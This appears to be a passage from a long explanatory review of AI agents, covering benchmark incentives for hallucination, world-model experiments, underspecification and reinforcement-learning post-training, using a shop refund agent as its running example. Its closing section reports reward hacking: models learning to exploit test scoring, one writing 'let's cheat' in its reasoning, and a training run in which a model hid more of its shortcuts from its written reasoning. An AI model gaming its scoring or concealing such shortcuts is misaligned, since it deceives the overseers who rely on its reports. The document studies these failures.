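$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had four frontier models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions included the scoring rules, the same method (adapted to pick the better answer when errors carried no penalty)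 improved every model's score at every penalty level.

The most telling result concerns a single small model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini:

| What GPT-5-mini was told | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Only right answers count, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The model's weights were the same both times, but adding one instruction produced about ten more wrong answers for every extra right one. The second row would still rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong without any such instruction.

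This shows that test scoring gives models an incentive to hallucinate, but not how much of the hallucination in finished models results from it, because nobody has published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained under the two kinds of scoring. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still misjudge it when it isn't told.

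### Who guesses, and how often

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test by an independent evaluation firm that does charge for errors. It asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

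This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A lucky guess counts as knowledge. A base model that never declined or half-answered would score 100%. In late October 2026 the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If each of these models got 600 of 1,000 questions right, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 false answers and Gemini 4 Argon 16.

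For three models, the published scores are enough to work out roughly what they did with all the questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Fable answers the most questions correctly but has the lowest net score. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would reverse the order, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test.

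The rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the original GPT-6 Astra guessed wrongly on 51% of the questions it missed, against 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had come in 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. (The firm dropped the easiest questions in October, so these figures don't compare exactly with the autumn ones.)

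Pretraining does not easily explain such a wide spread. Carbon and Opus differ by about seven points in correct answers but by a factor of nearly four in wrong ones. Later training is the most likely cause, because that is where developers teach a model when to decline. But each company also pretrains its own models, so none of these comparisons holds pretraining fixed. GPT-5-mini's two rows show more clearly that whether a finished model guesses or declines can change almost completely while its knowledge stays the same. Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows, but the floor on false statements applies only while the model fills those gaps by following the patterns in its pretraining data.

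### When the guess becomes an action

A refund agent needs facts such as whether a particular parcel came back on Tuesday. These facts don't appear in the pretraining data, so the agent has to look them up. Search and databases reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess returns whenever a search finds nothing. An agent trained to finish as many cases as possible gets no credit for stopping to say that the warehouse record is missing.

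The harm from a wrong guess depends on how the guess is used. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If a chatbot tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30, the customer can still check the policy, and a worker can refuse the refund. An agent that makes the same mistake issues the refund itself, and may then write to the customer, update the stock records and close the case.

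The arithmetic used for the tests also gives a rule for when an agent should act. Suppose a correct refund saves the shop $5 of a worker's time, a wrong one costs $45, and passing the case to a worker gains and loses nothing. The penalty is nine times the reward, so the agent should issue a refund only if it is more than 90% sure the refund is correct. A chatbot whose wrong answers do about as much harm as its right answers do good could reasonably answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A tendency to guess that does little harm in conversation can therefore cause large losses once the same model can make payments.

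Telling a model the stakes helps, but it didn't help enough in the SimpleQA experiment. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four frontier models declined more often. Without the consistency check, they still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. These models were from 2025, and recalling obscure facts is harder than reading an order record.

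## Does pretraining teach a model how the world works?

A refund agent could get its first thousand cases right by learning the shop's rule, which is to refund customers who return the parcel within 30 days, or by learning that workers refund customers who quote a tracking number. The shortcut works as long as only customers who returned their parcels in time have tracking numbers. If the shop then starts printing a tracking number on every order, an agent that learned the rule will still decide correctly, but one that learned the shortcut will refund anyone who quotes the number, including customers who kept the parcel.

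If predicting text taught models the rules behind the text, we would have some reason to trust agents in situations nobody had tested. Researchers discuss this idea in terms of world models, which are internal representations that a system can use to predict the results of different actions. The term is used loosely, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it has become a label for everything that current AI lacks, as 蒋 (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes a representation of the current state of things from a model of how actions change it. A refund agent needs both, because it has to know that an order has arrived and that returning part of it rules out an exchange.

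### What a capable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can't adapt well to enough different changes without learning what causes what. In their setting, the agent sees some facts, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Someone then changes the surroundings, for instance by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low under all such changes and mixtures of them, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the surroundings.

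Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. A simplified version shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the doctor should operate whenever the chance of disease is above one half. A share q of the patients on the ward certainly have the disease. The others have all taken a drug, which leaves an unknown share x of them ill. The doctor knows q but can't tell the two groups apart, so each patient's chance of disease is

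$$q + (1-q)\,x$$

We can calculate x from the value of q at which the doctor starts to operate as q gradually rises. If that happens at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625x = 0.5, so x is 0.2. A doctor who decides correctly at every value of q must in effect know that the drug leaves 20% of patients ill, even if nobody ever asks about the drug.

This theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, which leaves out most of what agents do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. They assume a world with fixed rules and a finite number of states, where the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. They also assume that the agent accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including either-or goals, and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times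 the best possible chance.

The proof relies on the either-or goals. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either mend a machine or fetch an engineer, and a competent robot's choice reveals which is more likely to work. A researcher can turn such choices into a measurement. Suppose the robot has to press a reset button 100 times, and has to commit itself beforehand to one of two goals: that the machine restarts more than k times, or that it restarts at most k times. If the robot switches goals at around k = 70, the button works about 70% of the time. Asking the same kind of question about every action in every state recovers the rules of the whole environment, without anyone looking inside the robot. The error is at most

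$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the estimate. Take a transition that happens 90% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1. With goals of up to 11 sub-goals, the estimate could be off by 14 percentage points. With 201 sub-goals it could be off by only about three. An agent with just a tenth of the best possible success rate would need goals of 1,801 sub-goals to give the same accuracy, so even a modest success rate on very long tasks requires detailed knowledge. But an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. It has to rank its actions, and a ranking doesn't fix the probabilities.

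Real agents usually fail completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, but a refund agent, for example, can't see the warehouse. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information.

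Both theorems start from good performance and conclude that the agent has a world model. They don't show that pretraining produces either the performance or the model. Richens and Everitt write that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean training is enough to learn one, and that no agent can learn one if the training data leave the causes undetermined. A shop also can't use the theorems to show that its agent is reliable, because they assume reliable performance across many goals or changes. They are more useful for showing that an agent is unreliable. If tests show that its behaviour implies a badly wrong picture of the shop, it can't be performing well on long and varied tasks.

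### Reading a board from a list of moves

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether prediction produces world models, and the best-known one uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Knowing which moves are legal thus requires knowing what is on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games,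 and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when it was trained on the activity of an untrained network. A network might hold such information without using it, so they also edited the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, rather than as black or white.

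So training on prediction alone can produce a representation of something that never appears directly in the data. But the training data contained 20 million random games, which reach many positions that sensible players would avoid. When trained on about 110,000 championship games instead, the network predicted an illegal move 5% of the time.

### Taxi routes with detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both gave valid directions for 99% of new journeys, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

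The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. The table gives the share of journeys that remained valid:

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

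A driver with a map would hardly notice a detour on one turn in a hundred, but the first network had trouble because it was trained on shortest routes, which never show how to get back from a wrong turn. The good driver's laps in Ross and colleagues' racing game similarly lacked examples of recovering from mistakes. Random walks contain plenty of wrong turns. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the random-walk network was also larger and was trained on about 30 times as many journeys.

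Testing one turn at a time would have missed the problem. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. They therefore checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When they drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others.

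They concluded that neither network had come close to learning the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a very good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's location in the network's internal representation to a different intersection, without changing the text. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network's next turn was usually correct for the new location.

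On this account, the network has learned the streets but sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so when the signal for the true position is weak, it can act as though the taxi were somewhere else. This happens mostly late in a long journey when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the researchers' test. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, success on journeys with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

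That partly overturns the original verdict on the random-walk network, but the verdict holds for the network trained on shortest routes, where only 13% of intersections met the same standard. An accurate map also doesn't help if the network can't use it to navigate, and many of the remaining journeys failed even with a stronger position signal.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers to such networks helped a great deal but widening the layers hardly helped, so size alone was not the remedy either. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a network with as many layers as the original but a quarter of the width completed 78% of the journeys with detours.

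### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains tides and the paths of cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to make predictions like Kepler's would discover anything like Newton's law.

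They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). To find out what it had learned, they trained it a little further on a new task and looked at how it extrapolated. The new task was to predict the force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses and the distance:

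$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

This network predicted the forces badly, although one that already represented planets in Newton's terms should need only a few examples to predict them well. A search for the formula that best described its predictions gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. One of the formulas was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

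In the same paper, an Othello network that was further trained to draw the board often put some discs in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its board matched those on the real one. The network seems to have learned only enough about the board to determine which moves are legal, which is all that predicting the next move requires. Li and colleagues' probe results are compatible with this, since an error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square per board.

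Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the network's failure to learn the law of gravity to the way the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned how the bins were arranged, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate the force.

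Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use:

- With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).
- With only two, it encoded the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

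The network with the longer history also made better predictions, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who judged the two networks by prediction error would therefore choose the Keplerian one, which fits ellipses, over the Newtonian one, which calculates forces. The Keplerian network works well until something new, such as a passing star, pulls a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network could handle such a case, but they didn't test this.

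### From small networks to large ones

All these networks are tiny by current standards, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. A frontier model is trained on physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan, and can state Newton's law when asked. Commentators often overlook this difference. 蒋's article presents the taxi experiment as evidence that large language models have no mental map, although the networks were trained only on directions and at least one of them did have a map.

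Researchers use games and street grids because they know the true state at every step and can score the network against it. They can't do that for most of what a large model reads about, so there is less evidence on large models. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 on a scale where full consistency is 1. The best of the eight, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. Those models are now old, and their successors have proved theorems that require keeping track of much more information than these puzzles do.

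Some developers train world models directly instead of relying on ordinary pretraining to supply the knowledge an agent needs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically to simulate the environments in which agents work. The paper's stated reason is that no general-purpose world model for these environments existed. LeCun also wants to train world models, but from video.

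The taxi results suggest one advantage of broad data. Training on random walks produced a much better map than training on expert routes because the walks covered more of the city, even though they are poor examples of how to drive across town. Text from the internet similarly contains many mistakes, odd cases and arguments about exceptions, so a model trained on it may learn more of the structure behind returns and refunds than one trained only on smooth transactions. This advantage is limited to situations the data cover, and general text can't cover a policy that a particular shop adopts next month.

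### When equal scores hide different models

The tracking-number shortcut is an example of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training), even when their design and training data are the same. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours one over another.

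In an underspecified problem, a model that has learned the right thing scores just as well as one that hasn't, and which of them training produces is arbitrary. This differs from a more familiar failure, in which relying on the wrong clue improves a model's score. For example, one program for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improved its predictions on the training data, so any model with the best possible score would have used it.

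D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training the same model several times, changing only minor details such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the network's starting weights. The copies scored about equally well on ordinary held-out data, but their results diverged on stress tests, such as distorted images or particular groups of patients. If the new conditions had just been harder, all the copies would have got worse together. The same pattern appeared in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

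If the shop's supplier retrains the agent by the same recipe and gets the same score, the new version may still react differently when the returns policy changes. A change in the customer's language can also affect how an agent performs. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English.

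D'Amour and colleagues studied models trained for particular tasks, before today's agents existed. Pretraining on broad data may reduce the problem by including more cases in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, but the problem remains where the data contain no such cases. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring how serious the problem is by counting the different models that fit the same data equally well. It concludes that minimising error on the training data can't guarantee good performance under changed conditions, and that developers have to add information about the task. Limiting the orbit network to two past positions added such information, since in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two. Nobody has an equally short description of what a refund agent should ignore, so the shop would have to write test cases for the changes it expects,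 including some in which a customer has a tracking number but never sent the parcel back.

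## How much of an agent's ability comes from pretraining, and how much from later training?

A shop that has written test cases for its refund agent can also train on them, as long as a program can mark the results. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it as the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

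1. The model attempts the same task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a score, r, which is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that task, μ, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

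4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to more tasks.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

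### Answers that almost never turn up

Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct answer on each attempt, and makes 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{64} \approx 6.2\%$$

About 94% of the time, then, the group contains no success and the model learns nothing. The starting probability makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include a success |
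|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% |

A single success among 64 attempts has an advantage of about 7.9, so training pushes the model strongly towards it. If training returns to each task ten times, the chance of at least one success rises to 47% for the 1 in 1,000 task but stays well below 1% for the 1 in 1,000,000 task.

Pretraining, together with any imitation that follows it, sets these starting probabilities. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that developers should therefore care about coverage, which is whether a model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. They define it as

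$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right)$$

Here x is a request, y is an answer to it drawn from the data, π is the probability of that answer in the data, and π̂ is the probability the model gives it. N is roughly the number of attempts available. The figure is the share of answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so lower is better, despite the name.

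A model with a lower log loss can be less likely to produce a right answer in many attempts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that every request has one right answer and that the data always contain it. Model A gives the right answer a probability of one half on every request. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 95% of requests, but only 1 in 1,000 on the other 5%, which all involve gift cards. The average log loss per answer is 0.69 for Model A and 0.35 for Model B, so a developer who went by log loss would choose Model B. But with 64 attempts per request, Model A will almost certainly produce the right answer to any request, while Model B will produce it for only about 6% of the gift card requests. Reinforcement learning would therefore have right answers to reward on far more of the gift card requests if it started from Model A.

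Chen and colleagues saw this kind of disagreement when they trained models on a reasoning task about graphs (networks of points and links). The models' fit to the data, measured by log loss, kept improving while their coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage better predicted whether at least one of many attempts at a problem would succeed. This may partly explain why Singhal and colleagues found that scores like log loss were poor predictors of how coding agents turn out.

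The paper's main theorem shows that pretraining on the log loss improves coverage, even though coverage isn't the training objective, and that the bound on coverage doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the answers. Like Foster and colleagues' theorem, it assumes that some setting of the model reproduces the data exactly. The data must also contain good answers to the task. The proofs concern drawing many answers and keeping the best. Chen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, but that researchers understand this less well. Developers can't calculate coverage directly because they don't know the true probabilities behind their data, so they have to use substitutes.

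### Drawn out or created?

Reinforcement learning might never add an ability if it can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had enough attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed gradually fell.

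A model might guess the right answer in that many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked. It also gave a high probability to the trained version's solutions. They concluded that the training selects from reasoning the base model can already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

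Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average on a single attempt is 6%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training then strengthens a style of solution that works on A but not on B, the model might solve A on 90% of attempts and B never. Its single-attempt average would rise to 45%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, would fall to 50%. A shop should still prefer the trained model, because its agent gets only one attempt at each customer's request.

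Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came to a similar conclusion by controlling which methods they taught a small model. They gave it arithmetic problems with made-up symbols for the numbers, which asked for either the result of a calculation or the starting number. They taught one copy of the model to always reason forwards, another to always reason backwards, and a third to choose between the two at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only copy at about 50%. The mixed copy reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. The researchers didn't see any copy develop a method it hadn't been taught.

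One reply is that the training in such experiments is too short. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a project in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could do on letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly. In the paper's own experiment, training in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic puzzles designed to require new strategies.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a puzzle in which a model shortens a string of letters by replacing groups of letters with single ones. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements. Solving the harder problems one replacement at a time would take more than the 256 tokens the model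 may write, so it has to take shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems on those levels within 16 attempts. Neither level was in the training set, so the model didn't have to solve those problems by chance to learn from them. It learned shortcuts on easier problems, some of which the base model could already solve, and applied them to the harder ones. Training can get round the missing signal in this way. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, within 16 attempts each. Before, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

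Pretraining still affected the outcome. The model found more shortcuts, and found them earlier, when the pretraining data showed many shortening steps in a row than when it contained about as many scattered ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports something similar with arithmetic stories. Reinforcement learning couldn't carry the model's skills over to a new setting (a school instead of a zoo, say) when examples from that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it could when they made up 1%, even on the hardest problems. That counts against Sutton's view that imitation gives a model nothing to start from.

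The same experiments explain much of the disagreement. Pretraining had covered problems of two to ten operations, and on these, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard mathematics. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or much too hard.

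Reinforcement learning can work without starting from imitation. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which AlphaGo Zero's co-creator David Silver recalls that it rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own. A player whose opponent is a copy of itself wins about half its games however badly it plays, so it always has successes to learn from, but nobody has an equivalent method for training an agent to handle refunds.

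Whether a shortcut built from familiar steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. The experiments agree more that later training works on tasks the model already completes occasionally, and on harder tasks it can learn by building on those. They used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the cleanest results come from puzzles. The 2026 proofs show that whole systems can do new things, but not how much each stage of training contributed.

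### Practising steps and doing whole jobs

A refund agent might learn separately to look up orders, check dates and file returns, and still fail at a case that needs all three. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested for this problem using lists and other data structures. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a 4 at position 2 of a list, and others on sequences in which each operation used the result of the one before. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, while training on single operations did little for sequences. In a small trial with tool calls, models trained on requests needing one call also did poorly on requests needing several.

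Their theory connects this to the length of the job:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T \times \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in practice, and T is the number of steps in the whole job. For each situation that can arise in a job without mistakes, we divide the average number of times it arises per job by its share of the practice examples. The coverage factor, C_T, is the largest result. It measures coverage of situations, whereas Chen and colleagues' coverage measures the probability of good answers.

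For a job of ten steps and an error rate of 1%, C_T is 10 if practice contains every situation in the same proportions as the job, so the job fails at most 10% of the time. But if two of the ten steps, on average, come just after a search for an order has found nothing, and only 2% of practice steps do, C_T is at least 2/0.02, or 100, and the bound allows the job to fail every time. T doesn't appear separately in the formula, but C_T can't be smaller than T if the agent has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. Foster and colleagues' bound for imitation didn't grow with length in this way because their model learned from recordings of whole runs.

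This is a worst-case limit, and an agent could do much better. But other experiments also suggest that models need practice at combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems made of two linked parts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69%, compared with 40% for training on ordinary problems. Models also have to learn the individual skills first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the separate skills and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning scored 37% on unfamiliar combinations, while a model that only imitated worked examples of combined problems scored 10%.

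Reinforcement learning can improve some combinations of skills more than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and used solution structures they hadn't seen in training, but they remained unreliable on some structures. A refund agent could similarly have a good average score but be unreliable on requests that require certain combinations of skills.

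### From sometimes right to usually right

Reliability depends less on whether an ability is new than on whether it works every time. Suppose a base model handles a certain request correctly on 60% of attempts, and training raises this to 98%. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting it right 20 times in a row rises from almost zero to 67%. Pass@20 would barely change, because it was already close to 100%.

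Later training can also make a model always fail at problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues sorted the Minerva problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them. After reinforcement learning, there were more problems that the model solved nearly every time and fewer that it solved on 10% or 20% of attempts, but there were also more that it never solved. A shop might accept that trade-off if it can find out which requests always fail.

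All of this requires a way to score the agent's work. A program can check whether the agent refunded the right order, but it can't as easily check whether the agent explained the returns policy fairly. Improving on scored tasks may also make the agent better at the rest of the job, but the shop would have to test that separately.

### High scores for the wrong thing

A system can also earn a high score without doing what its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets points for reducing visible clutter, and so hides things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. They collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them reward hacking, and conclude that building on foundation models hasn't solved the problem and can make it worse.

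Yao and colleagues' refund test has a gap of this kind, because it could pass an agent that files a return without the customer's confirmation. If a developer trained an agent on the test's grade, skipping the confirmation question would score as well as asking it. If simulated customers sometimes got confused by the question and gave up, skipping it would score higher, and training would gradually teach the agent to skip it.

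The letter puzzle also had a loophole, because its score depended only on the format and the final letter, not on whether each replacement followed the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still kept invalid steps rare. Retraining the model on its own successful attempts did not keep them rare, because the model copied every step in those attempts, good or bad. GRPO also learns from failures, and it makes a step less probable if the step appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. This works only while bad steps tend to end in failure. If a trick reliably earns the point, it appears mostly in successful attempts, so GRPO reinforces it.

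Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks whose scoring could be exploited. Both models reliably learned to exploit it, and also did so in tasks built quite differently from those in training. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that scoring the steps as well as the result reduced reward hacking in their arithmetic stories, but they could score each step because they had written the problems themselves and knew the correct value at every point.

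Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

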